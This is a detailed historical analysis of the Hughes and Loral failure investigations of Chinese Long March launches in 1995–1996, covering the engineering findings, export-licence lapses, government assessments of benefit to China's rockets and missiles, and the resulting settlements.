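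The insurers now had more influence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Hughes began its own investigation at their insistence. Chinese engineers feared that a finding against the fairing would make future Long March launches uninsurable. In May Herron outlined a possible deal in which both sides would blame the wind and Hughes would not share its concerns about the fairing with others. In exchange, the Chinese would pay $8 million still owed on Apstar 2, buy the replacement satellite from Hughes and provide good design reviews of the fairings on two newer rockets. But Cromer warned in June that the insurers and customers would not "let us skate on this issue again."

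A joint statement on July 23 nevertheless named two possible causes: wind damage to the fairing, and damage to the satellite from vibration where it and its upper stage met the rocket. In October Michael Armstrong, who ran Hughes's parent company, agreed with Chinese officials to present the insurers with a "consolidated solution" in which each side would correct its own suspected part. China reinforced the fairing, adding a support beam for the dome, and set stricter wind limits for launches. In November and December 1995 the Long March 2E successfully launched two satellites built by other companies. Since those were winter flights, the repair had probably worked.

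### Teaching a method

Hughes passed on more in 1995 than a list of weak parts. To tell whether a fairing will survive, engineers first have to know what forces will act on it, and they calculate these with a finite element model. The model divides a structure into many small pieces connected at grid points and gives each piece a mass and a stiffness. A computer then solves an equation of motion for every point at once:

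M·a + C·v + K·x = F

Here x is how far each point has moved, v is its velocity and a is its acceleration. M, C and K describe the structure's mass, damping (how quickly vibrations die away) and stiffness. F is the outside force, including engine thrust, wind and buffeting. The solution shows how hard each point will shake and how much stress each piece will bear.

A satellite vibrates differently on a rocket than on a test stand because the satellite and rocket flex together. Engineers therefore combine the satellite maker's model with the rocket maker's and solve them as one structure, a procedure called coupled loads analysis. If the rocket maker's model is too crude or omits a force, every load the analysis predicts may be wrong, and a part built exactly to specification can break.

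Hughes found this kind of error in the Chinese work, and its report said that the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the state body responsible for the rocket, "did not adequately take buffeting into account." Hughes's loads team went to Beijing to work with the academy's engineers on their method. The team compared vibration data from satellites launched on Long March, Atlas and Ariane rockets and extended its own satellite model to cover vibrations of up to 100 cycles per second instead of 75. Other Hughes teams calculated the air pressure around the fairing, with help from the company's missile division, and analyzed the stresses on the fairing's rivets.

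In July 1995 a CIA analyst visiting the Hughes factory happened to discuss this work with one of its engineers. The analyst later recalled the engineer saying that he had described to the Chinese both the analysis he had done and the process they should follow. By the analyst's account, each side had done its own calculations, and they argued over whose were right. He had understood that the export license limited such contacts, but he heard about "a free-flow exchange." He was recalling a conversation from three years earlier, though his account fits Hughes's own report on the team's work in Beijing.

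Correcting a partner's method teaches more than identifying a broken part because the partner can use the method again. Advice to strengthen a rivet helps with one fairing at most. China added fasteners after the 1992 failure, and the fairing broke again. Engineers who can predict the loads correctly can find the weak part in a rocket that no American has seen. Missile designers use the same analysis to work out how a missile and its warhead will affect each other in flight.

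The Defense Department later thought it reasonable to infer that Hughes had passed on enough know-how to correct the Chinese approach. It relied on an incomplete set of Hughes documents because no American official had been present. Hughes may have taught the Chinese thoroughly, but it did not yet trust their results. At the end of the inquiry, it listed among its lessons that it could not rely on the Chinese alone for coupled loads analysis.

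### How Commerce cleared the Hughes report

The Commerce Department's license for Apstar 2 barred Hughes from giving China Great Wall detailed design data and required a State Department license for anything on the munitions list. On February 21, 1995, Donald Leedle, who coordinated Hughes's export controls, recorded that Commerce licensing officer Gene Christiansen had told him that nearly everything to be exchanged with the Chinese, apart from minor satellite data, came under the State Department. Eight days earlier, Hughes had given China Great Wall a presentation on the failure. Hughes met with Christiansen and his supervisor on March 3, and by Leedle's account they agreed that any data that could improve the rocket would need a State Department license.

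On April 28 Leedle and Herron returned to Christiansen with charts on the fairing's weaknesses and asked whether they could show them to the Chinese. He said they could. The charts repeated the 1993 point about the rivets and covered two problems that Hughes had not raised with the Pentagon that year. On August 15 Herron sent Christiansen the final report, along with a report by an independent review team and an executive summary, which named the fairing's design as the most probable root cause and listed concerns about its rivets, nose cap and shape. Nine days later Christiansen cleared all three for release. He used a commodity classification form, which normally records how Commerce's export rules treat a product, and wrote that the papers contained no design or production data on the rocket.

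Christiansen did not consult the State or Defense Department. He later said that he had seen no design data in the papers and had assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, as Hughes had argued. The House Select Committee asked five agencies, including Commerce, whether a fairing is part of the satellite or the rocket, and all five said the rocket. Christiansen acknowledged that his approval was a mistake, since the report analyzed the fairing's design in depth. Even if the report had been less detailed, he had no authority to license help with a rocket on the munitions list.

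Officials elsewhere in the government had noticed the lack of safeguards. On the day of the crash, an Air Force major wrote that the investigation had none in place. On May 31 Mark Rochlin, an Army lieutenant colonel monitoring Motorola's launches, reported that Chinese officials were giving other launch customers detailed briefings on the inquiry. In his opinion, Hughes had already exceeded its Commerce license. He raised the matter with David Tarbell, whose agency ran the monitoring, and listed an official in a State Department science office as a recipient of his memo. Rochlin retired a few days later and never learned whether anyone had acted.

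The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that neither Hughes nor Commerce alerted the State Department to the investigation. Hughes did, however, tell the department about the crash within a day, send it a plan for recovering the debris and make informal inquiries about a license. Still, the department did not review the investigation report before it went to China, and no monitor attended any of the meetings.

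### Hughes's case

Dorfman defended Hughes at a July 1998 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *An Industry View of the Satellite Export Licensing Process* (1999). He said that the company had shown Commerce its materials before sharing them and had received approval each time, and that the Pentagon could have sent monitors but chose not to. He also argued that the people who wrote the rules had not anticipated failure investigations, and that fairings had nothing to do with missiles. He proposed putting future failure investigations under the State Department and offered to pay for monitors at every launch.

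The approvals are the strongest part of this defense. A monitor signed off on the 1993 slides, Commerce approved the 1995 report in writing, and both officials should have known better. But Hughes's own staff also knew that improvements to the rocket needed a State Department license. Leedle acknowledged knowing this, and said that he and Herron had relied on Christiansen's judgment anyway.

Dorfman's other claims are weaker. When senators pressed him, he agreed that, as far as he knew, Hughes had not invited the State Department to take part, and he could not say why nobody had asked the Pentagon. When Senator Carl Levin asked whether satellite makers had an irresistible incentive to help the rockets succeed, Dorfman replied that Hughes never went beyond the interface and did not know enough about rockets to improve them. Wittmann's paper and the stress calculations contradict that answer.

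Hughes also argued that it had not provided a defense service. According to Lamb (2019), the company told the State Department that it had withheld all technical data and that the Constitution protected its advice as speech. The department rejected both arguments, citing its rule on help that uses only public information. It never charged Hughes over Optus B2, citing the passage of time and conflicting memories. Lamb thinks Hughes was probably right to expect a refusal if it had applied for a license, and questions the point of licensing help that involves nothing secret. The coupled loads work suggests a reason to license such help, since China needed help applying the theory even though it was in textbooks.

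In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million settlement with the State Department that covered Apstar 2 and other matters. In a statement that Boeing (2003) published, the companies conceded that Hughes should have obtained State Department licenses before giving its failure analysis to Chinese nationals or to insurers.

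## Loral and the Intelsat 708 crash of 1996

Hughes had advised China on a nose cone, which China's deployed missiles did not have. In the spring of 1996, engineers from Loral and Hughes reviewed the failure of a rocket's guidance system, a part that every long-range missile needs. Loral had no license for the review, and no monitor attended it. A Loral manager faxed the engineers' report to Beijing before any American official had read it. The main technical account is the House Select Committee's *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*, an afterword to its chapter on the case.

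### The crash and the wreckage

At about 3 a.m. on February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B lifted off from Xichang carrying Intelsat 708. The rocket's guidance system failed two seconds later, according to Flight International. The rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower, flew roughly parallel to the ground and hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. The explosion, equivalent to between 20 and 55 tons of TNT, destroyed a nearby village. China Great Wall reported six dead and 57 injured. Other estimates put the death toll at about 100.

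Captain Prichard was still the only monitor at the site and could not check whether Chinese searchers handed over the satellite's pieces unexamined, as the safeguards agreement required. Chinese officials took the Americans to the crash area at 10 a.m. but kept them off the debris field until late afternoon, about twelve hours after the crash. One explanation was that the field was dangerous, which is plausible because Americans who searched it complained of severe headaches. News reports suggested that Chinese officials wanted time to look for the satellite's encryption devices, and a Loral employee suspected that they were removing bodies.

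The recovery began the next day. Staff from Loral, Intelsat and the guard company Pinkerton worked alongside Chinese soldiers, and Loral shipped the debris to California on February 19. Prichard could not watch them all at once, and nobody on the American side knew what Chinese searchers had picked up on the first day.

The most sensitive pieces were two encryption boards, one in each of the satellite's command processors. They protected the link that ground controllers used to operate the satellite, and their algorithm was secret. Prichard reported that the searchers had recovered the satellite's encryption equipment. Muhammad Wahdy, a Loral engineer, wrote in a February 17 memorandum that they had found an estimated 30 percent of the command processors, a smaller claim that Prichard acknowledged. Engineers in Palo Alto then searched the debris for the boards and did not find them.

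The Palo Alto finding is more credible. The engineers there were looking specifically for the two boards, while Prichard was judging fragments on a hillside, and the boards carried no distinguishing mark except a serial number. Loral's records don't settle the question, because its custodian listed the boards as "destroyed" shortly after the crash. Pentagon policy called for that entry whenever a board was launched into orbit, and the Pentagon did not ask for proof.

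The encryption boards probably burned, since they sat next to the satellite's propellant tanks. The House Select Committee thought that even if China did find them, it would have had difficulty extracting the algorithm. The National Security Agency, which designs such equipment assuming that someone will eventually capture it, saw no risk to other satellites because each one had its own cryptographic key.

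### The guidance unit and the first diagnosis

An inertial measurement unit lets a rocket track its orientation, velocity and position without any outside signal. In the type used on the Long March 3B, a small platform sits inside nested, pivoting frames called gimbals. Gyroscopes on the platform sense any rotation, and electric torque motors turn the frames to cancel it. The platform therefore keeps the same orientation while the rocket turns around it, and the angles between the frames show the rocket's tilt. Other instruments measure acceleration, which the rocket's computer adds up over time to get velocity. It adds up velocity in the same way to get position.

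This depends on the platform staying level. If a frame's motor loses power, the platform can tilt, and the computer will steer to correct an error that the rocket does not have.

The guidance platform on the older Long March 3 had three frames. If the rocket tilts far enough, two frames can line up in the same plane, and the platform can no longer turn freely in every direction, a problem engineers call gimbal lock. The Long March 3B had a new unit with a fourth frame, the follow-up frame, to prevent this, and the unit weighed 48 kilograms instead of 140. Some insurers felt that China should have told them about the change before the launch.

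On February 27 China Great Wall announced that the platform had failed. On March 28 it listed four possible causes: a broken wire to the torque motor of the inner frame, a jammed inner frame, a break in the follow-up frame's circuit, and stress from the flight environment. By mid-April its engineers had narrowed the search to the inner frame and considered the broken wire the most likely cause.

Telemetry (data radioed to the ground) showed that the platform had swung back and forth three times during the flight, in cycles of a little over seven seconds. A single broken wire did not seem to explain this, so the engineers proposed that the loose wire had touched its contact and come away again three times.

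### What the insurers wanted

Hughes was due to launch another satellite, Apstar 1A, on a Long March 3 in early April. The Chinese argued that the older rocket was not at risk because it had a different guidance unit. This did not satisfy the insurers, who had paid almost $500 million in claims on earlier Chinese launch failures and had seen two Hughes investigations end without an agreed cause. Jacques Masson, who ran the Paris office of the insurance broker J&H Marsh & McLennan, wrote that the underwriters had been flexible after the first failure and less so after the second, and that now "there is no place for any flexibility."

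At a meeting in Beijing on March 14, the broker's Paul O'Connor presented two conditions for insuring Apstar 1A: a final Chinese report on the crash and an independent review of it. Western launch companies routinely accepted such reviews. Arianespace, for example, convened an outside committee after each of its failures.

Masson suggested three retired French rocket experts for the review. The insurers did not ask for Americans, and the French underwriters doubted that Loral, a satellite maker, knew enough about rockets to reach a convincing conclusion. China Great Wall never gave the broker permission to approach the French candidates. Intelsat, which was canceling its remaining launches in China, declined to take part. On about April 10, while Wah Lim, a senior vice president of Loral, was in Beijing to hear about the investigation, China Great Wall asked him to chair the review. Lim telephoned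 Loral's president, Robert Berry, for permission and then accepted.

A panel of retired Europeans would have met the insurers' demand at least as well, and ITAR would not have treated its advice as an American defense service. But Loral had its own reasons to take the job. Its Mabuhay satellite was the next payload for a Long March 3B, and Loral had to decide by May 10 whether to go ahead. In June 1995, it had also signed a ten-year technology development agreement with China Aerospace Corporation, China Great Wall's parent. Berry said he agreed because of serious safety problems at Xichang.

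### The Independent Review Committee

Lim named the panel the Independent Review Committee. He recruited colleagues from Loral, two senior scientists from Hughes (John Smay and Robert Steinhauer), a German engineer from Daimler-Benz Aerospace, and retired experts from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. Nick Yen of Loral, who had managed the Intelsat 708 launch campaign, was the committee's secretary.

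The president of China Aerospace Corporation convened the review committee. Under its charter, the members were to give an opinion on China's findings, assess the cause themselves, review the planned repairs, recommend improvements and provide China Great Wall with copies of all their working papers. On April 16 Lim showed the insurers a chart that listed the committee's objective as "To ensure the success of future Long March series launches."

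Loral had a Government Security Committee that could have stopped this. The Defense Department required the committee to oversee Loral's handling of controlled technology because foreign companies owned 49 percent of the business. On April 11 Berry told the committee about Lim's new role. Stephen Bryen, an outside member, recommended that Loral send any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it. Everyone agreed, but nobody was assigned to tell Lim.

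The review committee first met in Palo Alto from April 22 to 24. The meeting began without an export control briefing. When someone raised the matter, Lim left the room, and about ten minutes later William Schweickert, Loral's technology control manager, came in with some charts. He had never prepared a briefing for a failure review and had learned only days earlier that Chinese visitors were coming. He told the members that Loral had no license for the meeting. In his view, they could still receive information, ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss anything in the public domain, but they could not disclose anything that would improve Chinese rockets or missiles.

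Four Chinese engineers joined the meeting on its second day, and 22 Chinese participants attended the sessions in Beijing on April 30 and May 1, according to CRS. On the evening of April 30, the members met privately in their Beijing hotel to compare notes. The House Select Committee heard testimony that China had almost certainly recorded the conversation. One member admitted that the group had said things there that it would not have said in front of the Chinese.

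### What the diagnosis left out

The review committee accepted that a broken wire in the inner frame was the most probable cause, but it would not treat the matter as settled, for two main reasons.

The Chinese had tested their theory with a "hardware in the loop" simulation, in which a real guidance unit runs while a computer simulates the rest of the rocket. The simulation matched the telemetry for only the first six to eight seconds of the flight. The members insisted that the explanation had to account for all 22 seconds, including the three swings. They also doubted that a wire had kept reconnecting. Once a circuit had failed, they pointed out, the platform could keep swinging back and forth without repeated pushes, a steady oscillation that engineers call a limit cycle. They called a single break "a much simpler, and more plausible, explanation."

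The other difficulty was that the follow-up frame's angle sensor had sent back a flat line for the whole flight, although the rest of the platform was swinging. The Chinese blamed a poor choice of resolution for that telemetry channel. The review committee told them it was "very critical" to explain the flat line properly.

Members of the review committee also suggested that the follow-up frame might have jammed, or that there might be a break in the feedback path, the circuit that carries the measured error back so that the motors can correct it. At the Beijing meeting, the Chinese had presented a chart of possible causes that ruled out everything except the inner frame. The committee recommended tests to confirm or eliminate each possibility.

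### A report by fax

John Holt, a British member, drafted the technical part of the report, and the others sent comments by fax and email. The finished report was about 200 pages long and included minutes, questions and answers, findings, and recommendations on wiring, testing, quality control and launch site safety. On May 7 Yen faxed a draft to the members and to China Great Wall at the same time.

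Loral's lawyers and export staff did not know this. Julie Bannerman, the general counsel, found the draft on her desk on May 9 and, worried that it might need a license, sent it to an outside law firm. On May 10 Duncan Reynard, the export control manager, came back from vacation and saw copies of the draft in Yen's office. He told Yen not to send them out without State Department approval, and by Reynard's account Yen said he understood. Reynard did not ask whether any had already gone out. The same day, Lim signed a cover letter and Yen faxed the final report, without its attachments, to China Great Wall.

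On May 13 Lim's office sent the report to O'Connor at the insurance broker. Lim promised in a letter, part of which the House Select Committee reproduces, that China Great Wall would not receive the report until Loral had an export license. China Great Wall had received the final version three days earlier.

The government found out from a trade newspaper, *Space News*, which reported that Lim had faxed the review to China. Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, read the article on about May 14 and telephoned Loral's Washington office to ask which license covered the work. The next day Reynard met Pentagon and State Department officials and told Kovac that the report had not gone to China. Reynard appears to have believed this, since he had dismissed the article as a mistake. Yen was in the room in Palo Alto when Reynard telephoned to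 describe the meetings, and Bannerman recalled that Yen did not correct him. On May 20, Yen admitted sending the report.

The State Department ordered both companies to stop, which canceled a third round of meetings planned for June, and asked them for a full account of what they had released. Loral had to recover its copies, and the broker returned 22 of them. On May 15, however, Lim had asked Yen to retrieve the report only from the foreign members of the review committee, not from China Great Wall.

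### How China changed its answer

Chinese engineers ran further simulations from about May 20 to June 20. Even a wire in the inner frame that kept breaking and reconnecting could not reproduce the whole flight. When they simulated a break in the circuit to the follow-up frame's motor, the result matched all 22 seconds, including the swings. The engineers then examined guidance units from the same production batch and found a bad joint between gold and aluminum in the amplifier that powered that motor. China Great Wall announced the new cause in September and presented the evidence at Loral in October.

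China denies that the review committee had anything to do with this. In *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), a chapter of its reply to the Cox report that the Federation of American Scientists put online, China says its engineers had never stopped suspecting the follow-up frame. It says they decided on April 9 to simulate the frame's failure, began writing the test plan on April 16 and needed a month to prepare. According to China, the review committee worked for only four days and saw only part of the evidence, because China did not want to reveal its manufacturing secrets.

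Some of this is persuasive. The follow-up frame was on China's own list in March, so the review committee did not introduce the idea. The House Select Committee was also wrong to claim that the review committee's members had identified the bad joint itself, as the Chinese reply points out. The members had suggested a jammed frame and a broken circuit, and nobody could have traced the fault to one amplifier without taking guidance units apart.

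But if China's engineers had already decided that the follow-up frame was to blame, as the Chinese account holds, it is unclear why they showed the review committee a chart ruling it out on April 30. They might have been withholding unproven results, as suggested in the reply, but the theory they presented was also unproven. The month of preparation does not settle the matter either, because by April 24 the review committee had asked for a simulation of the whole flight, almost four weeks before the tests that China later described to Loral.

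The review committee most likely led the Chinese to reconsider a possible cause they had dropped too early. They might have returned to it anyway, since the data did not fit their theory. The House Select Committee's technical afterword acknowledges that the review may only have sped up the Chinese investigation, but adds that China might otherwise have accepted the wrong answer and lost another rocket.

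### How a question can be help

Schweickert's briefing treated questions as harmless. Asking why the follow-up frame's sensor showed a flat line gave the Chinese no American data, but it showed them that experienced engineers did not believe the line was a telemetry error. Insisting that an explanation account for all 22 seconds of the flight gave them a test that their preferred theory could not pass.

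Recommending a test can help even more, because testing is expensive. By China's own account the simulation of the follow-up frame required new flight software, mathematical models of the rocket, a test platform and cables. Investigators with several suspects cannot do all that for each of them at once, so advice on where to look next can save them weeks. Agreement is useful too, since investigators who learn that they are on the right track can stop looking elsewhere. (In this case some of the agreement was bad advice, because the members had endorsed the inner frame as the most probable location.)

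One participant in the review told the House Select Committee that it was hard not to become too detailed when looking for a cause, and that members might have asked "leading questions which you're not supposed to." Schweickert was also wrong to tell the members that they could freely discuss public information, since a defense service need not involve anything secret. Handing a foreigner an encyclopedia article does not require a license, but an experienced engineer who offers the same article during a technical discussion may need one, because choosing the article is part of the help.

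The recommendations on quality raise the same issue. Training staff and inspecting soldering are standard advice, but the members gave it about a particular product, after touring the plant and seeing workers carelessly handle what looked like flight units. In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions for the Long March 3B, far more than it had listed a year earlier. They included acoustic tests for every guidance platform and double wiring for its moving connections. The House Select Committee found corrective actions that matched every recommendation in the review's report, but Loral replied that none of the improvements resulted from the review. The match is weaker evidence of the review's influence than it looks, because any competent manufacturer might have chosen several of these measures, and China had already proposed better soldering and acoustic testing at the Beijing meeting.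 Even so, some of those proposals followed questions that the members had asked in Palo Alto.

### Loral's defense

In a statement of May 18, 1998, summarized by CRS, Loral told its critics that the Chinese alone had investigated the crash and had traced it to a defective solder joint, "a 'low-tech' matter." According to Loral, the review committee agreed with the Chinese finding without running tests or supplying test data, and noted only that China would need more tests to be certain. Loral said it had discussed the committee's work with American officials and had not believed that it needed a license. It admitted that it had violated its own policy by giving the report to China before consulting the State Department. Loral had told the department in a June 1996 disclosure that its staff acted in good faith and that the harm to American interests appeared minimal.

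The joint was indeed a simple fault, and replacing a bad batch of amplifiers does not improve a rocket's design, but finding the fault was harder. Loral's statement also treats two different diagnoses as one. The review committee had agreed with China's earlier conclusion that a joint in the inner frame was most likely to blame. After tests of the kind the committee had recommended, China abandoned that conclusion and blamed a joint in the follow-up frame's amplifier.

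On April 23, Yen told a meeting at the US Trade Representative's office in Washington about the crash, the review and the planned report. He did not mention that Loral had no license, and none of the officials present has been identified as an export licensing officer. Loral conceded in its disclosure that the meeting could not count as government consent.

Loral's licenses are the main problem for its defense. The 1992 and 1993 licenses for Intelsat 708 covered the launch but did not authorize a failure investigation, and they prohibited any help that might improve Chinese rockets. Two newer licenses, for the Apstar 2R and Mabuhay launches, explicitly excluded technical data on rocket failures. Loral received the second a week after the crash. On April 3, about a week before Lim accepted the chairmanship, Loral itself proposed new wording for both that would require approval before the release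 of "questions and comments about Long March launch failures." The company therefore knew that a question could be a transfer, but three weeks later Schweickert told the members in a briefing that they could ask questions.

Some of the staff seem to have acted in good faith. Bannerman sought legal advice within a day of seeing the draft, and Reynard tried to stop it. Good faith is harder to see in Lim's letter of May 13, which contradicted what he had signed on May 10. Lim refused to be interviewed by the House Select Committee despite a subpoena, so his explanation is not on record. The Justice Department later ended its criminal investigation of Loral without bringing charges. Yen had earlier reported his concerns about Hughes's part in the 1995 investigation, so he knew that such reviews were risky.

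Much of the rest was neglect. In January 1995 Loral had assigned someone to write its export control procedures within a year, but they still did not exist in July 1996. Loral's president, executive vice president and export control manager were all in Europe during the Palo Alto meeting.

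## The penalties, and the dispute over what China learned

Loral had called the harm from its review minimal. Between 1996 and 1999 the Defense Department, the CIA, the State Department, an interagency team and committees of both houses of Congress made their own assessments, which disagreed partly because they addressed different questions. Some asked whether Hughes and Loral had needed a license, others whether Chinese rockets had become more reliable, and others whether Chinese missiles had. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, and the evidence is strongest on the first and weakest on the last.

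### The missing licenses

The Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration finished a classified assessment of the Loral review on May 16, 1997. Its analysts concluded that Loral and Hughes had "committed a serious export control violation" by performing a defense service without a license, and that the review had also violated the safeguards agreement with China. They recommended sending the matter to the Justice Department, which opened a criminal investigation that September. In December 1998, according to the House Select Committee, the Defense Department also called Hughes's work on the Apstar 2 failure a defense service that was clearly outside the Commerce Department's authority.

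Hughes had told the State Department in June 1996 that its engineers' part in the Loral review involved no unauthorized export. Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist on Soviet and Chinese missiles, wrote the missile chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues of the House committee's findings. He argued that government policies and jurisdiction were so ambiguous that it was unclear whether the companies had needed a separate license.

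There was confusion in the 1990s over who licensed satellites, but much less over rockets, which never left the munitions list. Loral's two newest licenses also expressly excluded rocket failures. Franklin also wrote that the government learned of the Loral report first from the company's disclosure and then from the press, but the order was the reverse. Hughes eventually gave up the argument. In the 2003 statement published by Boeing, the two companies accepted full responsibility for the missing licenses "notwithstanding Hughes' prior public comments to the contrary."

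### What the rocket makers gained

Defense Department analysts first assessed the Loral review of the Intelsat 708 crash in August 1996. They counted 18 violations in the minutes and reports, saw a potential for moderate harm to national security, and said they would have advised against a license. They also noted that if one of the other faults the review had raised proved to be the cause, the reviewers would have "solved the guidance problem" for China's rocket academy. In September China announced a new diagnosis that blamed one of those faults, in the follow-up frame.

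Other officials were less definite. The State Department wrote in March 1997 that the information "could significantly improve" the manufacture, reliability and maintenance of the Long March 3B's guidance system. The Pentagon's security office thought reliability would probably improve. In 1998 an interagency team asked to settle the differences found that the review may have helped China discover the fault more quickly, and that the advice could improve its rockets. The team's conclusions were still in draft when the House committee finished its investigation.

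All these assessments relied on documents and timing, which can't show that China would have missed the fault without the review. The interagency team worried less about the faulty amplifier than about China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods, which Chinese engineers could use on later failures and other rockets.

The Hughes assessment rested on even less evidence. The Commerce Department did not give Hughes's reports to the Defense Department until mid-1998, and the set was incomplete. The analysts called their findings "necessarily preliminary." From their experience monitoring other launches, they assumed that Hughes and Chinese engineers had discussed much more than the papers recorded. They had firmer evidence that China then strengthened the fairing, improved its coupled loads analysis, tightened its wind limits and changed the guidance system to compensate for wind. All four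 changes matched Hughes's recommendations.

The Chinese government denied that any of this had required American help. In its reply to the House committee, which FAS put online, it said that a Chinese journal had described in 1980 how to build the mathematical model of a satellite, and that a Fudan University textbook later included the method. It also said that the Long March 2C and Long March 3 flew with the same type of fairing as the Apstar 2 rocket, without reinforcement, and that every later launch had succeeded.

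Because the method had been published, Chinese engineers could have known it, but Hughes complained that the rocket academy had applied it badly by not properly accounting for buffeting. The other fairings are a better argument, although they would have to match the Long March 2E's in shape as well as construction. Hughes's engineers noted that NASA guidelines classed the airflow around that rocket's fairing as unstable and strongly recommended wind tunnel tests. Two of the Long March 2E's seven flights ended in explosions.

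Franklin also argued that the House committee had presumed Chinese engineers did not fully understand buffeting and learned to calculate it from Hughes, when nobody knew what the missile program already understood. He was right, but the same Chinese institutes worked on both rockets and missiles. If the missile designers had better methods, it is odd that their colleagues did not use them on a rocket that had already failed once.

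Franklin was closer to the government's analysts on Loral than his tone suggests. He agreed with the interagency team that the review may have helped China find the fault faster, though he considered it one of many sources of advice. The Stanford volume's summary also conceded that the Western engineers' example of rigorous fault analysis might help China design future rockets and missiles. Franklin's main complaint was that the House committee's overview presented possibilities as facts. It stated that the information "has improved the reliability" of Chinese rockets, while the Defense Department had mostly written of what was likely or possible. The complaint is fair, particularly for the Loral case.

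He also argued that more reliable Chinese rockets were not a bad outcome, since they mostly launched American-built satellites. This was true for the satellite companies and their insurers, but American policy did not allow them to help improve Chinese rockets in return for more reliable launches. The Long March also launched Chinese military satellites, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence worried that better rockets would improve China's military reconnaissance and communications even if its missiles did not improve.

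### Twenty-seven successes in a row

According to CRS, China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 20, 1996, through the end of 2002. This improvement after the three explosions raised the question of whether American help was the reason.

China's own figures allow a rough test of whether the run was luck. Its reply to the House committee counted 57 Long March launches by May 1999, of which six had failed. If every launch had an independent 51-in-57 chance of success, the probability of 27 successes in a row would be:

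(51/57)^27 ≈ 0.05

That is about one in twenty. The 57 launches include some from the run, so the earlier success rate was lower and the run was even less likely to be luck. But a count that begins just after a bad spell is bound to look impressive. On balance, the rockets probably became more reliable.

The run of successful launches could have several causes. China's 44 corrective actions after the Intelsat 708 crash may have helped, whether or not the review prompted them. Chinese engineers were also gaining experience and may have had help from other countries. The Long March 2E did not fly after December 1995, so none of the 27 launches tested the fairing that Hughes had helped to repair. Launches with the Long March 3B's guidance unit are more relevant to Loral's review, but they would probably have succeeded whether China found the bad amplifiers with or without help.

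China noted in its reply that the Long March 2C had flown 14 times in a row without failure before the Apstar 2 inquiry. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats the later run of successes as proof of American help, but it doesn't show that China learned nothing. Its engineers could have learned a great deal from Hughes and Loral without needing it on any of the later flights. Settling the matter would require knowing how the same rockets would have performed without the advice.

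### From rockets to missiles

The CIA made the mildest assessment, reporting in June 1996 that the Loral review's written report had disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how. Its analysts had studied only that report, and only for its effect on ballistic missiles. Some Pentagon analysts thought the review was likely to make China's missiles, especially their guidance systems, more reliable. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the CIA looked for technology in the report, while the Pentagon analysts also considered the benefit of having experienced engineers check a diagnosis.

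The lessons could have reached missile designers through Chang Yang, deputy director of the Beijing Institute of Control Devices, who attended the review's meetings in both Palo Alto and Beijing. The House committee believed that anything important he heard had probably reached them. His attendance doesn't show that they used any of it.

The committee also judged that the Long March 3B's guidance unit could be adapted for the DF-31, a new intercontinental missile that China planned to move by road. Its technical expert noted that the unit was small, light and accurate enough to target American cities, but that it would need strengthening to survive on a mobile missile and that China would probably choose a better system if it had one. Franklin called the idea overly speculative because a mobile missile accelerates harder than a space rocket and is shaken on the road. He and the expert differed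 little on the engineering, but the committee put more weight on whether China could adapt the unit than on whether it was likely to, which was Franklin's main concern.

Hughes's help was even less directly useful for missiles. The House Select Committee expected that even China's future road-mobile missiles would probably not have fairings. A submarine-launched missile or one carrying several warheads might. American agencies agreed that any gain would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy. The Defense Department thought that the benefit would be limited largely to a better fairing and that the help had probably not altered the strategic balance. It still objected, because American policy was to give no help at all.

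Some of the disagreement came from these different standards, since the policy counted any useful advice as a failure, while a military commander would ask how much difference it made. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in October 1998 that transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally," though he also said they had helped China solve a guidance problem on one missile sooner. A month earlier Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official, had testified that satellite launches had not benefited China's existing intercontinental missiles. He was speaking only of transfers the government had authorized, and he could not discuss new missiles in public.

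Motorola's Iridium launches caused a similar argument. China built a dispenser that released two satellites from one rocket, and Air Force intelligence analysts reportedly concluded in December 1996 that China could modify it to release several warheads. They found no evidence that China was doing so and expected such a system to be less accurate than American and Russian ones. The House committee later found that Motorola specified what the dispenser should do but did not tell China how to design it. John Pike pointed out that warheads, unlike satellites, have to survive the heat of reentry.

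The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that technology from American companies had entered China's deployed force of intercontinental missiles. The finding was important but limited, because China had developed and fielded most of that force before the United States approved its first satellite for a Chinese launch, so advice given in 1995 and 1996 could hardly have shaped it. Any effect would have appeared in newer missiles, and the committee warned that it might not show for several years, if at all. By then it would be hard to separate from China's own progress and from other foreign help, which the committee thought was probably more important than anything learned during the satellite launches.

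The committee nevertheless concluded that the transfers enabled China to improve its present and future missiles. It based this partly on the assumption that China would apply any improvement in its rockets to its missiles wherever it could. The assumption is sensible, given how closely the two programs worked together, but it is not evidence that China had done so. The committee was more careful in its introduction, where it said that national security would have been damaged if China integrated the technology into its missiles.

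By the committee's account, the intelligence agencies had come to agree that the Loral review could strengthen China's design and testing practices and make its space rockets more reliable. They also agreed that China would try to use anything new it had learned, and that this knowledge would probably reach both its rockets and its missiles eventually. They still disagreed on how likely it was that China had already used the information and how much that mattered.

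### The settlements

The State Department could penalize the companies without proving that any missile had benefited, because acting without the required licenses was itself an offense. It settled three cases in three years. The Lockheed Martin case concerned the Chinese kick motor, and the other two dealt mainly with the failure investigations.

| Company | Settled | Charges | Cash | Compliance spending | Total | Position on the charges |
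|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000 | 30 | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million | Neither admitted nor denied |
| Loral | January 2002 | Draft letter only | $14 million | $6 million | $20 million | Neither admitted nor denied |
| Hughes and Boeing | March 2003 | 123 | $20 million | $12 million | $32 million | Conceded that licenses were required |

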